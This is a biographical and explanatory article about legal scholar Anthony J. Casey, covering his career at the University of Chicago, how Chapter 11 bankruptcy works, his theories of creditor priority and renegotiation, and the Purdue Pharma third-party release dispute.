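# Anthony J. Casey: Career and Scholarship in Bankruptcy, Corporate Law, and Machine Learning and Law

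## Education, law practice and posts at the University of Chicago

Anthony J. Casey is an American legal scholar who works on corporate bankruptcy, business law and finance. He holds the Donald M. Ephraim chair in law and economics at the University of Chicago Law School and is faculty director of its Center on Law and Finance, according to the school's current faculty directory. Most of his writing is about companies that cannot pay their debts and what courts should do when lenders fight over such a company. A smaller group of papers, written with the economist and lawyer Anthony Niblett, is about how machine learning could change the form of laws and contracts.

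Casey studied economics and political theory at Georgetown University, graduating in 1999, and earned his JD (the American professional law degree) at the University of Chicago in 2002. These dates come from a CV he wrote in about 2019, which is still on a Harvard Law School server. It is the best dated record of his early career, but it isn't evidence of what he does now. According to *Anthony J Casey*, a profile from the Becker Friedman Institute, the university's economics research institute, he earned the JD with High Honors and won the John M. Olin Prize for the outstanding student of law and economics.

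Law and economics is the study of legal rules by the incentives they create and the costs they impose. If a factory's smoke dirties the washing at the laundry next door, a lawyer might first ask whose rights the factory has violated, while an economist wants to know what each business would have to spend to avoid the damage, and which rule would lead the one with the cheaper remedy to use it. The University of Chicago Law School regards itself as the birthplace of the approach and has housed an institute for it since 2011. The school's *About the Coase-Sandor Institute* mentions contract law, corporate governance, taxation and criminal justice among the fields where its faculty apply it. Casey's bankruptcy articles and his papers with Niblett belong to this tradition.

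From 2002 to 2003, Casey clerked for Joel Flaum, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago. A clerk researches the judge's cases and helps draft opinions. Casey joined Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz as an associate in 2004 and moved to Kirkland & Ellis in 2006, where he became a partner in 2008. He had spent a summer at each firm as a student. His practice covered merger litigation, securities litigation, white-collar investigations, class actions and corporate bankruptcy. Bankruptcy became his academic field, and most of his writing since assumes some knowledge of how an American company goes through it.

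### How Chapter 11 works

Chapter 11 is the part of US bankruptcy law under which a company restructures its debts, usually while it keeps operating, as when an airline continues to sell tickets. The premise is that a business can run out of money and still be worth keeping. Hall (2026) made this point about small firms in *UConn Researcher’s Insight on Small-Business Bankruptcy Recovery Draws the Attention of Congress*, saying that financial distress "does not necessarily mean that the underlying business isn’t worthwhile".

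A case normally starts when the company itself files a petition with a bankruptcy court. The company does not have to prove that it is insolvent, though a judge can dismiss a petition filed in bad faith. Creditors can also force a company into bankruptcy, usually in a group of three or more, but they seldom do.

When a company files for bankruptcy, its property passes to a new legal entity, the bankruptcy estate, which the existing managers run as a "debtor in possession". In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Levitin & Lubben on the Federal Corporate Law of Bankruptcy* (2026), law professors Adam Levitin and Stephen Lubben stress how odd this arrangement is. They complain that judges often defer to state corporate law even though federal law creates the estate. A judge who finds fraud or gross mismanagement can replace the managers with a trustee.

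Filing also triggers the automatic stay, which requires creditors to stop collecting. They may not sue for what the company owes them, seize its equipment or continue existing collection suits. Suppose a company is worth $100 million as a running business and $60 million in pieces. It owes $70 million to a senior lender with a claim on all its assets, and $60 million to unsecured suppliers and bondholders. Each creditor does best by grabbing something early, since another will take whatever it leaves behind. If they all do this, the company ends up in pieces and $40 million of value is lost. The stay prevents them from doing so while they negotiate. It has exceptions. For example, a lender whose collateral is losing value can ask the judge for protection or for permission to take the collateral.

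Priority is the order in which people with claims on the company collect. Secured lenders are paid first, from the assets that back their loans. The costs of the case come next, including lawyers' fees and the bills of suppliers who deliver after the filing, followed by certain wages and taxes. Ordinary unsecured creditors are paid after that. Shareholders are last and often get nothing.

In the example, ignoring the costs of the case, a break-up gives the senior lender $60 million and everybody else nothing. If the company survives and is worth $100 million, the senior lender recovers its full $70 million and the junior creditors share $30 million, half of what they are owed. But much of this comes as new debt or shares in the reorganised company rather than cash, so somebody has to value the company. At $140 million, the junior creditors recover everything and the old shareholders keep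 $10 million. At $75 million, the junior creditors share $5 million. Junior creditors therefore tend to argue for a high valuation and senior creditors for a low one, and each side brings an expert.

The proposed settlement is called the plan. Only the company may propose one for the first 120 days, and the judge can extend that period to as much as eighteen months. The plan sorts claims into classes and sets what each class will receive. Creditors then vote by class. A class accepts the plan when more than half of its voting creditors are in favour and those creditors hold at least two-thirds of the money owed to all who vote in the class. The majority's decision binds the rest, so one bondholder cannot block a deal that nearly everyone else wants.

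After a favourable vote, the judge must still confirm the plan. To do so, the judge must find that the company is likely to be able to carry it out and that every creditor who voted no will receive at least as much as in a liquidation. If an entire class votes no, the judge can still impose the plan on it, which bankruptcy lawyers call a cramdown, but only if at least one other class whose rights the plan alters votes yes and the plan is fair to the class that objected. For unsecured creditors, fairness means, roughly, that nobody below them in the order of priority may receive anything on an old claim until they have recovered in full. Cramdown fights are expensive and the outcome depends on the judge's valuation, so the parties do most of their bargaining with a possible cramdown in mind.

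### Leaving practice

In March 2026 the University of Chicago Law School published a short profile, *Anthony Casey, ’02, Donald M. Ephraim Professor of Law*, in a series on alumni who became academics. In it, Casey explains why he gave up his partnership about a year after getting it. He had not considered an academic career when he graduated. About six years into practice (closer to five, by the dates on his CV), he noticed that he most liked mentoring younger lawyers and working on new legal problems, including problems from cases that were not his. As a professor, he said, he could have "a much broader mentoring base" and "craft [his] own research agenda". He asked Douglas Baird, a bankruptcy scholar at the Law School, for advice, and left Kirkland in 2009.

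This recollection dates from some seventeen years later and comes from a series meant to interest other alumni in the same path, so it is likely to be positive. His CV does support one part of it, that he came to the idea of becoming a professor late. He published an article in 2002, the year he graduated, on whether courts should restrict a defendant's right to volunteer for execution, and the next articles listed are from 2012. Lawyers who plan to become professors usually try to keep publishing, so a ten-year gap fits his account.

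Baird and Casey later wrote articles together on when creditors can withdraw from a reorganisation and on how companies divide themselves into separate legal entities. Baird was chairing the National Bankruptcy Conference when it elected Casey.

### The Bigelow Fellowship and the faculty

Casey entered teaching through the Bigelow Fellowship, a two-year teaching and research post for people starting academic careers. It is named after Harry A. Bigelow, the dean who founded the programme in the 1930s, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bigelow Program*. Fellows teach legal research and writing to first-year students, who write two legal memoranda over the autumn and winter. A second class covers advocacy, negotiation and contract drafting, and the two classes make up a tenth of the first-year credits. Each fellow has a section of about 32 students, according to the school's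 *Bigelow Legal Research and Writing Program*.

Although the Bigelow is called a two-year fellowship, the University of Chicago Law School's advertisement for fellows starting in 2024 or later offered one year, with possible reappointment for a second. Fellows would hold the rank of lecturer, and the school asked for promise in scholarship as well as teaching. The fellowship is a route to a professorship because fellows have time to do research and senior professors nearby to read their drafts. Adam Chilton, the current dean, began at the school as a Bigelow Fellow, and Niblett was also a Bigelow Fellow.

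Casey began teaching at the University of Chicago Law School in 2009 as a Bigelow Fellow and Lecturer in Law, and became an assistant professor in 2011. His initial rank as a lecturer probably explains why sources disagree about when he joined the faculty. *Anthony Casey*, a profile on the UChicago News site, gives 2009, while *Where Research Meets the Real World*, a Law School interview from the summer of 2021, says he joined the full-time faculty in 2011.

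From 2012 to 2014 he co-directed the Bigelow programme, starting a year after his own fellowship ended. In the 2026 profile he said that this work "exposed me to different approaches and areas of law" that helped his scholarship. He became a full professor in 2016 and held the Ephraim chair by the time of the 2021 interview. By 2019 his regular courses were bankruptcy, business organizations and civil procedure, and he had also taught seminars called "Rules and Cheating", "Villains – Real and Imagined" and "Artificial Intelligence".

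In 2013, Casey testified before the American Bankruptcy Institute's Commission to Study the Reform of Chapter 11. In 2016, he chaired the Association of American Law Schools' Section on Creditors' and Debtors' Rights.

Casey was deputy dean from 2020 to 2023. Some biographies still list him in that post, including the National Bankruptcy Conference's *Anthony J. Casey*, but the Law School's directory now lists Emily Buss as deputy dean, and the 2026 profile shows that his term has ended.

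The National Bankruptcy Conference is a non-partisan group of about sixty lawyers, law professors and bankruptcy judges whose main purpose is to advise Congress on how bankruptcy law is working and on proposals to change it. Casey and Alice Belisle Eaton, a restructuring lawyer at the firm Paul, Weiss, were the two people elected to it at the same time, according to the University of Chicago Law School's undated announcement, *Anthony J. Casey Elected to National Bankruptcy Conference*. He seems most likely to have been elected between 2020 and 2023, because his CV of about 2019 does not list membership and the Conference's biography of him appears to date from his years as deputy dean. This is a guess from two web pages, and the Conference could have posted an old biography after a later election.

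### The Center on Law and Finance

Casey proposed the Center in 2019 and has been its faculty director from the start. It was one of three centers that the school launched under Thomas Miles, who became dean in 2015, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's biography of Miles. The University of Chicago Law School's *Academic Centers* describes the Center's purpose as advancing research on how law shapes financial systems and connecting that research to practice, mostly by bringing academics, practitioners and judges to the same events. In the 2021 interview, Casey said that if he writes an article on how a bankruptcy court should handle a certain type of case, he wants the lawyers and judges with such cases to read it. He said he also wants to hear from them what is going on in real deals.

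The Center planned to make its public debut in March 2020 with a conference on judicial valuation, which is how judges decide what a company or an asset is worth. The pandemic prevented that conference and a second one on international insolvency. Casey remembered thinking, "The Center didn’t launch." He and his colleagues instead ran nearly a dozen online events over the next year or so. When GameStop's share price shot up in early 2021, he and two colleagues, Todd Henderson and Josh Macey, put together a public explanation within days, and more than 100 people watched. A session on the Caesars casino bankruptcy drew a similar audience, including professionals who had worked on the case.

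The same three professors taught a seminar in the spring of 2021 in which 14 students developed proposals for protecting investors. The students got weekly feedback, and in May they presented the results to a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets. That February, the Center and the University of Virginia's law school held two workshops on race and business law, one on research and one on teaching. Some other events were for students choosing courses. At others, Chicago's fellows presented to senior professors and law-firm partners just before applying for academic jobs.

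Later in-person conferences included a judicial valuation conference in 2022 and, in 2023, a financial restructuring roundtable and a conference on litigation finance, the business of funding other people's lawsuits, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Center on Law and Finance Events*, a short list for 2022 to 2024. The valuation conference was held again on 19 and 20 March 2026, with a panel on valuation problems specific to bankruptcy, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *2026 Chicago Judicial Valuation Conference* (2026). One panellist was a partner at Kirkland, Casey's former firm. Paul, Weiss' *Kyle Kimpler to Discuss Judicial Practices in Asset Valuation at Chicago Conference* (2026) adds that the programme also covered merger appraisals and corporate litigation.

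It is hard to judge how much of this reaches the courts. The account of the early years comes from the school's own interview with the Center's founder, which offers almost no measure besides attendance figures. Practitioners do attend the events, which is some evidence that they find them useful, and judges invite Casey to theirs. The programme for a 2026 conference of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, lists him as speaking on "Bankruptcy Exceptionalism", a label for the complaint that bankruptcy courts follow their own rules.

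The Center's other regular conference, a yearly meeting on insolvency and restructuring, is more academic. The Center organises it with partners at Harvard and at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Researchers present unfinished papers, and practitioners comment on them. Harvard hosted in 2024 and Chicago in 2025, according to the Wharton Initiative on Financial Policy and Regulation's *Wharton-Chicago-Harvard Insolvency and Restructuring Conference*. The 2026 meeting took place in Philadelphia on 18 and 19 September. Wharton's *2026 agenda* lists a session on bankruptcy theory on the first morning. The first paper in that session was a game-theoretic treatment of the "creditors' bargain", the theory Casey had taken up in his own first article on Chapter 11.

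## Arguments about what corporate bankruptcy is for

### The creditors' bargain and the junior creditors' option

Thomas Jackson introduced the creditors' bargain theory in a 1982 article and developed it with Baird over the following years. Jackson proposed that bankruptcy law should copy the deal creditors would make if they could negotiate before any trouble arose. Since a race to seize assets leaves them worse off as a group, they would all have agreed to hold back, and the theory treats the automatic stay as a term of that hypothetical agreement.

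Lawyers drew two principles from the theory. The first is to maximize the value of the company as a whole. *Bankruptcy on the Side* (Ayotte, Casey and Skeel 2017) describes this as doing what a single owner of all the assets would do. The second is to respect creditors' pre-bankruptcy rights unless changing them would help maximize that value. Most law-and-economics scholars thought this implied absolute priority, the rule that senior creditors must recover in full before junior creditors get anything.

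Casey's first article on Chapter 11, *The Creditors' Bargain and Option-Preservation Priority in Chapter 11* (2011), accepted the theory but disputed that conclusion. Casey argued that absolute priority takes away a right that junior creditors have outside bankruptcy and gives senior creditors one they never had.

Suppose a firm is equally likely to be worth 140 or 20 in a year, and owes its senior lenders 100. If we ignore interest, a buyer today would pay the average, 80, and the senior lenders would take all of it. If everyone waits, the senior lenders will collect either 100 or 20, which is worth 60 to them now. The junior lenders will collect either 40 or nothing, which is worth 20 to them now.

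Waiting doesn't change what the firm is worth, but it moves 20 from the senior lenders to the junior lenders, so they fight about when to sell. The senior lenders gain from any sale above 60, so they would welcome an offer of 65 for a firm worth 80. The junior lenders receive only what a buyer pays above 100. They would oppose a sale at 115, even though that is far more than the firm is worth, because they would get 15 from the sale and waiting is worth 20 to them. Giving either group control therefore creates bad incentives, since senior lenders would sell too cheaply and junior lenders would stall.

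The junior lenders' position is equivalent to a call option, a right to buy something later at a fixed price, which here is the 100 owed to the senior lenders. Casey's rule, option-preservation priority, would let the junior lenders keep the option or pay them for it. The firm could give them warrants, which are tradable rights to buy its shares later. Or it could sell for 80 and pay them 20, leaving the senior lenders 60. Each group then gets what waiting would have given it. Under this rule, the senior lenders would refuse the offer of 65, since paying for the option would leave them only 45. The junior lenders would have no reason to block a sale at 115, since their 20 would be safe.

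The senior lenders also have an option, the right to foreclose. Casey and Boone therefore say in *A Primer on Option Valuation in Restructuring* (2025) that senior lenders must never receive less than a liquidation would bring. If the senior lenders in the illustration could raise 70 by selling the company's assets separately, they would keep 70 and the junior lenders could have at most 10.

The American Bankruptcy Institute's reform commission made a similar proposal in December 2014, under the name "redemption option value". Gelber, Hillman and colleagues (2015), in *Redemption Option Value*, called it a "tax" on senior creditors, who would have to give up part of their collateral's value without being paid in full. Calling it a tax assumes that the whole value belonged to the senior creditors, which Casey denies. By contrast, Jacoby and Janger (2018), in *Tracing Equity*, think the commission's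 version gives secured creditors too much.

A more practical worry is that a judge would have to value the option. Casey and Boone reply that judges must value companies anyway, and that mistakes about options cost less and lead to less litigation. In an example they repeat from the 2011 article, a firm is worth $90 and owes a senior lender $100, and the judge's valuation will be 20 percent too high or too low. Under absolute priority, the junior creditor gets $8 if the valuation is too high and loses nothing if it is too low, so it always has a reason to go to court. If the junior creditor instead holds an option worth $10, the same error produces $12 or $8, so the senior lender can offer $10 and both sides can avoid the hearing.

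This argument works if the judge's percentage error is about the same for options as for firms, but it may well be larger for options. In the example where the firm is worth either 140 or 20, a judge who thought the outcomes were 150 and 10 would still value the firm correctly at 80, but would value the option at 25, a quarter too high. The error is still only 5 in money, so the example does less to weaken Casey and Boone's point about cost than their point that valuing an option is no harder than valuing a firm.

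The strongest objection concerns the incentives of those who run the firm afterwards. Hynes (2026), in *Bankruptcy Redemption Options*, argues against the multi-year options that several scholars and the commission have proposed. The former creditors would control the company, but the option holders would exercise their options and take the gains if it did very well, so the former creditors would invest too little and avoid risk. Hynes thinks options lasting months could achieve the most plausible benefits. Casey and Boone had already recognized this problem, which they call overhang, and they propose paying for the option in cash. That removes the overhang but makes the judge's valuation unavoidable. They also admit that the length of the option is a vexing question, and lean towards an arbitrary date, perhaps after the three or five years that Baird has suggested.

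Casey's position has changed over time. In *Beyond Options*, Casey and Morrison (2016) wrote that protecting options is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good bankruptcy system. They imagined two lenders, each owed $100 and each with a lien on an asset that would fetch $50 in foreclosure. In bankruptcy, the whole firm could be sold for $210. They argued that the loan contracts can't settle who owns the extra $110, because the lenders wrote them knowing that bankruptcy law would override them. They concluded that the surplus belongs to nobody in particular, and that the law should pick the priority rule that wastes least.

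They also pointed out that Chapter 11 damages senior creditors' options. For example, if a lender's collateral will be worth either $140 or $60, a judge can value it at $100 and make the lender accept a promise of $100 over time. If the company keeps the promise only when the collateral rises, the lender gets $100 or $60, an average of $80.

Their remedy was to involve judges less. After a default, senior lenders could sell the firm either subject to warrants for the junior investors or free of them. If the sale was free of warrants, the junior investors could ask a court to appraise whether the price was too low. By 2025 Casey was again defending option-preservation priority, though with more emphasis on the incentives it creates than on anyone's prior entitlement. The incentive argument is the better one, since the $110 example is hard to answer if the case for the rule depends on prior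 entitlements.

### Why companies build webs of subsidiaries

Priority rules apply once a company is in bankruptcy. Investors can also plan ahead, because bankruptcy applies to legal entities and a company can choose which assets to put in each one. *Entity Partitioning and Tailored Bankruptcy* (2013), a summary of an article Casey co-wrote, calls this "tailored bankruptcy" and warns that judges may undercut it by keeping related entities together.

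Many large companies create subsidiaries and then have them guarantee one another's debts. These guarantees seem to undo what subsidiaries are usually said to do, which is separate unrelated risks. A bank that understands hotels doesn't want its loan to depend on an oil refinery, so the company puts the refinery in a separate entity and finds it a lender who knows oil. Yet Kodak's bankruptcy consisted of sixteen cases, and each entity had guaranteed the secured debt of the others. Often, too, a single main lender lends to the whole group, so the companies can't be creating subsidiaries to match each asset with a specialist lender.

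In *The New Corporate Web*, Casey (2015) explained the combination as a way to give the main lender a choice later on, which he called selective enforcement. For example, a bank might lend to a luxury hotel on Chicago's lakefront and a budget hotel near the airport, both run by the same entrepreneur. If the budget hotel gets into trouble, the entrepreneur may be a bad manager, in which case the luxury hotel will probably get into trouble too, or may just not understand budget travellers.

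In the first case, the bank wants to act against both hotels at once, and the guarantees let it. Without them, it would have to wait for the luxury hotel to default too, while the owner gambled with what was left. In the second case, the bank wants to leave the luxury hotel alone. Casey supposes that both loans were expected to return 10 percent, that the budget hotel's return has dropped to 5 percent, and that the bank can earn 9 percent elsewhere. The bank should pull its money out of the budget hotel and keep the other loan, which still earns more than the alternative. Separate entities let it confine enforcement to the budget hotel. If one entity owned both hotels, any enforcement would affect the whole entity, and other creditors could use the resulting default or bankruptcy to extract concessions.

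Casey argues that a separate mortgage on each hotel would not be enough for the bank. A mortgage determines who gets paid from which asset, but creditors sue legal entities and force those entities, not individual assets, into bankruptcy. If one entity owned both hotels, a dispute over one would still involve all of that entity's creditors.

Casey's best real example is Sunstone Hotels, which let ten of its forty-two hotels go into default. Its bondholders could have called a default across the company, but they voted to waive that right, and Sunstone gave up the ten hotels and kept the rest. Casey notes that such cases seldom appear in bankruptcy records because they are partly meant to avoid bankruptcy. That explanation is reasonable, but this half of the theory still rests on few observed cases.

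The theory is harder to apply in court. Casey thinks that judges should be suspicious when a hotel company guarantees a refinery's debts, since an outside investor could provide the guarantee more cheaply and the hotel's creditors bear a risk they can't monitor. This would require judges to decide how closely two businesses are related. Casey concedes that they have no good way to measure this, and that a court telling Apple to stay out of telecoms would be alarming. He recommends only that courts treat the lack of any relation as evidence in close cases where there are other signs of abuse.

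### Contracts between lenders

Selective enforcement is valuable only if few lenders have the option. If many do, any of them can spread a default. Lenders to the same company therefore often restrain one another through intercreditor agreements, contracts that set their rights against each other. Typically a junior lender promises not to interfere in bankruptcy, for example by objecting to a sale that the senior lender supports. If the junior lender objects anyway, a judge has to decide whether, and how far, to enforce the promise.

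Courts have been inconsistent. In the bankruptcy of Boston Generating, an electricity company, the senior lenders supported a $1.1 billion sale that would pay them nearly in full and leave the junior lenders with little or nothing. The judge let the junior lenders object because they had not given up that right in language "clear beyond peradventure", but approved the sale anyway. In the bankruptcy of Momentive, a silicone maker, the judge applied the same test and awarded the senior lenders no damages. In RadioShack's bankruptcy, by contrast, the judge held a lender to its promise and refused to hear its objection.

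Ayotte and colleagues think judges should read the contract normally and limit the remedy. If courts enforce only the clearest waivers, lenders will write broader ones, as law firms were already advising them to do. In their view, a lender who breaks the promise should pay expectation damages, the amount that puts the other lender where it would have been had the promise been kept. Courts should order the lender to keep quiet, or enforce a penalty written into the contract, only when it is plain that nobody outside the agreement will be harmed.

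One of their numerical examples shows why. A senior and a junior lender have an agreement, and the company has unsecured creditors who are not party to the agreement. The company can be sold quickly or reorganised, and conditions at the time are equally likely to be good or poor.

| Who receives what | Quick sale | Reorganisation, good conditions | Reorganisation, poor conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
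| Senior lender | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Junior lender | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Unsecured creditors | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Total | 200 | 240 | 210 |

Reorganising is better overall in both conditions, but the senior lender loses 80 by it. If a court holds the junior lender to a promise to support the quick sale, the creditors as a group lose 40 or 10. If the junior lender can break the promise by paying 80 in damages, it will, because it and the unsecured creditors together gain more than that from reorganising (120 or 90).

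The two lenders wouldn't write that remedy into the contract themselves because a higher penalty suits them better. With a penalty of 120, the unsecured creditors must hand over their entire gain of 100 to get a reorganisation in good conditions. In poor conditions the price is too high and the quick sale goes ahead. The two lenders average 220 this way, against 217.5 with a penalty of 90. They accept the risk of losing a good deal because the unsecured creditors bear most of the loss.

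The example assumes that the junior lender can renegotiate once bankruptcy starts but the senior lender cannot, perhaps because a large syndicate holds the senior loan. The authors admit that damages don't always give the best result if the junior lender is the one who can't bargain. They still prefer damages because a judge can reject a bad objection but can't do much about an offer of financing that a silenced lender never made.

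Their proposal depends on courts calculating damages accurately. Damages that are too low encourage lenders to break promises they should keep, while damages that are too high work like the penalty. One of their replies is that courts calculate complicated damages all the time and that a large bankruptcy is itself a long series of valuations. This is fair, but it is in tension with *Beyond Options*, written a year earlier, in which Casey and Morrison treated error-prone valuation by judges as a root problem of Chapter 11. Damages would at least be simple in a case like Boston Generating, where the sale went through, so the junior lenders would have owed little more than the cost of answering their objection.

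Dressel (2025) finds that lenders still dispute what basic terms such as "common collateral" cover, how far a junior lender can waive its right to take part in the case, and whether a judge can impose a plan that conflicts with the agreement.

### Bankruptcy as renegotiation

*Bankruptcy on the Side* was based on the creditors' bargain, part of which Casey had already begun to doubt. In *Bankruptcy's Endowment Effect*, Casey (2016) argued that courts and scholars cared too much about preserving the rights creditors had before bankruptcy, and should concentrate on preventing opportunism that reduces a firm's value. In 2019 he developed this into a general theory in a draft, *A Structured Renegotiation Theory of Corporate Bankruptcy*. That August he summarised the argument for an Oxford law blog in *The New Bargaining Theory of Corporate Bankruptcy and Chapter 11's Renegotiation Framework*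 (Casey, 2019), complaining that supporters of the creditors' bargain had struggled to explain what stops creditors from bargaining for themselves. The Columbia Law Review published the full version, *Chapter 11's Renegotiation Framework and the Purpose of Corporate Bankruptcy* (Casey, 2020).

His own explanation starts from incomplete contracts, which either don't cover everything that might happen or have terms that depend on facts nobody could prove to a court. Financial distress involves so many parties and possible events that every contract with a distressed company is incomplete. The parties can then exploit the gaps to extract money from one another, which economists call hold-up. Parties whose investments pay off only if the relationship continues are the most vulnerable to hold-up.

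Suppose the company in the earlier Chapter 11 example, worth $100 million running and $60 million in pieces, cannot operate without one machine. A lender has a lien on the machine, which would fetch $2 million at auction. Without bankruptcy law, that lender could demand far more than $2 million for leaving the machine in place, because removing it would cost everybody else up to $40 million. If several lenders were in the same position, their demands could add up to more than $40 million, and the business would break up.

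Casey argues that bankruptcy law exists to limit such threats so that the parties can reach a new deal. In his view, the automatic stay, the company's first chance to propose a plan and the judge's power of cramdown all serve this purpose, and Chapter 11 leaves the parties to negotiate most of the substance.

This departs from the creditors' bargain in two ways. Jackson asked lawmakers to work out what creditors would have agreed to. Casey objects that lawmakers face the same uncertainty that prevented the creditors from writing the contract, so they should instead help with the bargaining that takes place once trouble arrives. The other departure concerns the idea that bankruptcy should respect existing rights, which Baird and Jackson named the Butner principle after a 1979 Supreme Court case. Casey calls it a fallacy, since bankruptcy "achieves its purpose by directly interfering with nonbankruptcy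 entitlements".

The two theories are similar in that the goal of both is the greatest total value. Casey still counts the effects on lending before any bankruptcy, so he would reject a rule that rescued companies but made credit much more expensive. The main practical difference is that under the older theory a lender's existing right stands unless there is a bankruptcy reason to change it, whereas Casey gives the right no special weight and asks whether changing it creates more value than it destroys.

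The most serious challenge comes from scholars who would leave more to contract. Robert Rasmussen proposed in 1992 that companies choose from a menu of bankruptcy rules, and Alan Schwartz has argued for private solutions over mandatory ones. In 2002 Baird and Rasmussen wrote that sophisticated investors already divide control in contracts that anticipate distress, so reorganisation law is largely unnecessary. Casey replies that negotiating in advance doesn't help if nobody can write the terms, and that since all distressed firms have this problem, a uniform system is more predictable than resolving each contract separately. His earlier work supports both sides. Sunstone's lenders planned for trouble and dealt with it out of court, while the lenders to Momentive and RadioShack signed detailed agreements and later litigated over them.

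The theory also requires judges to distinguish between motives that can be hard to tell apart. A creditor who rejects a plan may be trying to extract more money from the others, or may honestly believe that the plan undervalues the company. Casey relies on procedure to separate the two, for instance by making a party produce evidence before it can exercise or remove a power. Whether bankruptcy judges should have so much latitude is part of a wider argument over "bankruptcy exceptionalism", which Jonathan Seymour attacked in a 2022 article and Mayer defended the following year.

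The older theory still has followers, as the game-theoretic paper at the 2026 Philadelphia conference suggests. The most controversial use of Casey's version has been outside disputes between lenders. If bankruptcy exists to prevent hold-up, it should reach anyone whose dealings are tied to the value of the continuing business, including people who are not bankrupt themselves. Casey lists third-party releases among the questions his theory can explain, and they became the central issue in the mass-tort cases.

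## The dispute over mass-tort bankruptcies and Purdue Pharma

### Why companies with injury claims file for bankruptcy

In a mass tort, one product or course of conduct injures thousands of people, who can then face the same problem as lenders to a failing company. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and 10,000 people each have a good claim for $200,000. The first 5,000 to win in court would take everything, leaving nothing for the rest or for people whose illness had not yet appeared. Chapter 11 stops the lawsuits, and a plan can pay each of the 10,000 about half of their claim, or somewhat less if it sets money aside for people who fall ill later.

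Companies also have their own reasons to file. A bankruptcy plan binds the minority who vote against it, and can bind future victims too. The usual alternative is multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles the pre-trial stages of many similar lawsuits. A settlement there binds only the people who accept it, so the company can pay billions and still face new suits.

Often another party, such as an owner, a director or an insurer, may be liable along with the company. That party may offer to pay into the bankruptcy estate in exchange for protection from later lawsuits. A provision in the bankruptcy plan that grants this protection is called a third-party release, and it is nonconsensual if it ends the claims of people who never agreed to it. The protected party doesn't have to file for bankruptcy itself.

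Judges began approving these releases in asbestos cases in the 1980s. Justice Brett Kavanaugh (2024), in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.*, defended them with the example of A. H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield, a defective contraceptive device. Nearly 200,000 people filed claims. The company's bankruptcy plan protected its directors and insurer from suits and provided for the victims to recover in full. Over 94 percent of the victims approved it.

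### The Purdue plan

Purdue Pharma, which the Sackler family owned and controlled, began selling the opioid painkiller OxyContin in the mid-1990s. In 2007 an affiliate pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug as less addictive than other painkillers, and thousands of lawsuits followed. Between 2008 and 2016 the family withdrew about $11 billion from the company, reducing its assets by 75 percent, according to the majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2024).

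Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. The Sacklers offered to pay $4.325 billion over a decade if the company's reorganization plan ended all opioid claims against them, including claims for fraud and wilful misconduct. Individual victims would receive between $3,500 and $48,000, before lawyers' fees. The bankruptcy judge approved the plan, but a district judge struck it down. The family then raised its offer to between $5.5 billion and $6 billion to win over eight states and the District of Columbia, and the federal appeals court in New York revived the plan.

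The main argument for the deal was that the victims would probably have received nothing from the estate without the Sacklers' money. Purdue alone was worth about $1.8 billion, and the federal government had a $2 billion claim that ranked ahead of the victims' claims. The Sacklers' contribution brought the amount the plan could distribute to about $7 billion. More than 95 percent of the creditors who voted supported the plan, though fewer than 20 percent of those eligible took part.

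### Casey and Macey's argument

Casey and Joshua Macey had defended such plans in *In Defense of Chapter 11 for Mass Torts* (2023). In a passage that Kavanaugh later quoted, they write that without a compulsory single forum, "tort claimants would rationally enter a race to the courthouse". Early winners would drain the company, and juries would give different amounts to people with similar injuries.

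They then argue that multidistrict litigation can't stop the race because, unlike a bankruptcy plan, it can't bind future victims or people who reject a settlement. The argument follows Casey's view that bankruptcy exists to stop people from holding up a deal.

The same reasoning applies to releases for people outside the company. A payment from an owner gives the victims more money, which they share under the plan instead of leaving it to whoever sues the owner first. In the Sacklers' case, Casey and Macey thought a lawsuit by the victims would have been "a costly endeavor with a small chance of success." The Sacklers faced a very small chance of a very large liability, so both sides had reason to settle. The bankruptcy judge had reached a similar view after a six-day trial, partly because much of the family's wealth was abroad and in trusts that creditors would struggle to reach.

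Their last premise is that judges should deal with abuse inside the bankruptcy case. In *Bankruptcy by Another Name* (2024), Casey and Macey call a company's ability to file for bankruptcy without being insolvent a leading virtue of American law. They would rather improve the procedure than restrict access to it. *The Mass Tort Claimants’ Bargain* (2023) examines their proposed reforms to disclosure and governance, and the rival idea of admitting only companies in genuine mass-tort distress.

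Courts already did some of this policing. The appeals court in New York weighed seven factors before it allowed a release, including whether the protected person had contributed substantial assets and whether at least 75 percent of creditors approved.

### The Supreme Court's decision

On 27 June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the Purdue plan by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority, joined by Justices Thomas, Alito, Barrett and Jackson. Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor and Kagan.

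The dispute was about a paragraph of the Bankruptcy Code that lets a plan include "any other appropriate provision" consistent with the rest of the Code. The paragraph follows a list of five kinds of terms that a plan may include, such as a sale of the company's property. Gorsuch interpreted the general phrase in light of that list. For example, a law that covers "cars, trucks, motorcycles, or any other vehicles" may apply to buses, but it doesn't apply to aeroplanes. The five listed terms all concern the bankrupt company's own rights and duties, so in his view the general phrase could not let a judge end claims between people who were not bankrupt.

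Gorsuch also compared the Sacklers with ordinary debtors, who must normally give up nearly all their assets and even then generally can't escape claims for fraud or wilful injury. The Sacklers wanted to escape those claims and keep much of their wealth. Congress had expressly authorized such releases only for asbestos cases, and nobody had shown the Court an American statute or case from before 1978 that allowed them.

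Kavanaugh thought the word "appropriate" gave judges broad discretion, which they had used for decades to solve collective-action problems. He pointed out that the law on asbestos cases came with an instruction not to read it as limiting judges' other powers. He also relied on a 2004 agreement in which Purdue had promised to cover the Sacklers' legal liability. If one victim won against the family, Purdue might have to pay, leaving less for everyone else. The US Trustee, the federal bankruptcy watchdog that had brought the appeal, replied that the promise did not cover bad faith and that judges had other ways to reject claims under it.

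Kavanaugh's best textual argument concerned settlements. A bankrupt company may settle its own claims against outsiders, which stops creditors from pursuing those claims on the company's behalf, with or without their consent. Gorsuch answered that those claims belong to the company, while the claims against the Sacklers belonged to the victims. That distinction seems right, but it doesn't explain what authorizes releases to which creditors do consent. Plans routinely include such releases, and Kavanaugh could find no authority for them except the same general phrase. Gorsuch said only that they might rest on different legal grounds.

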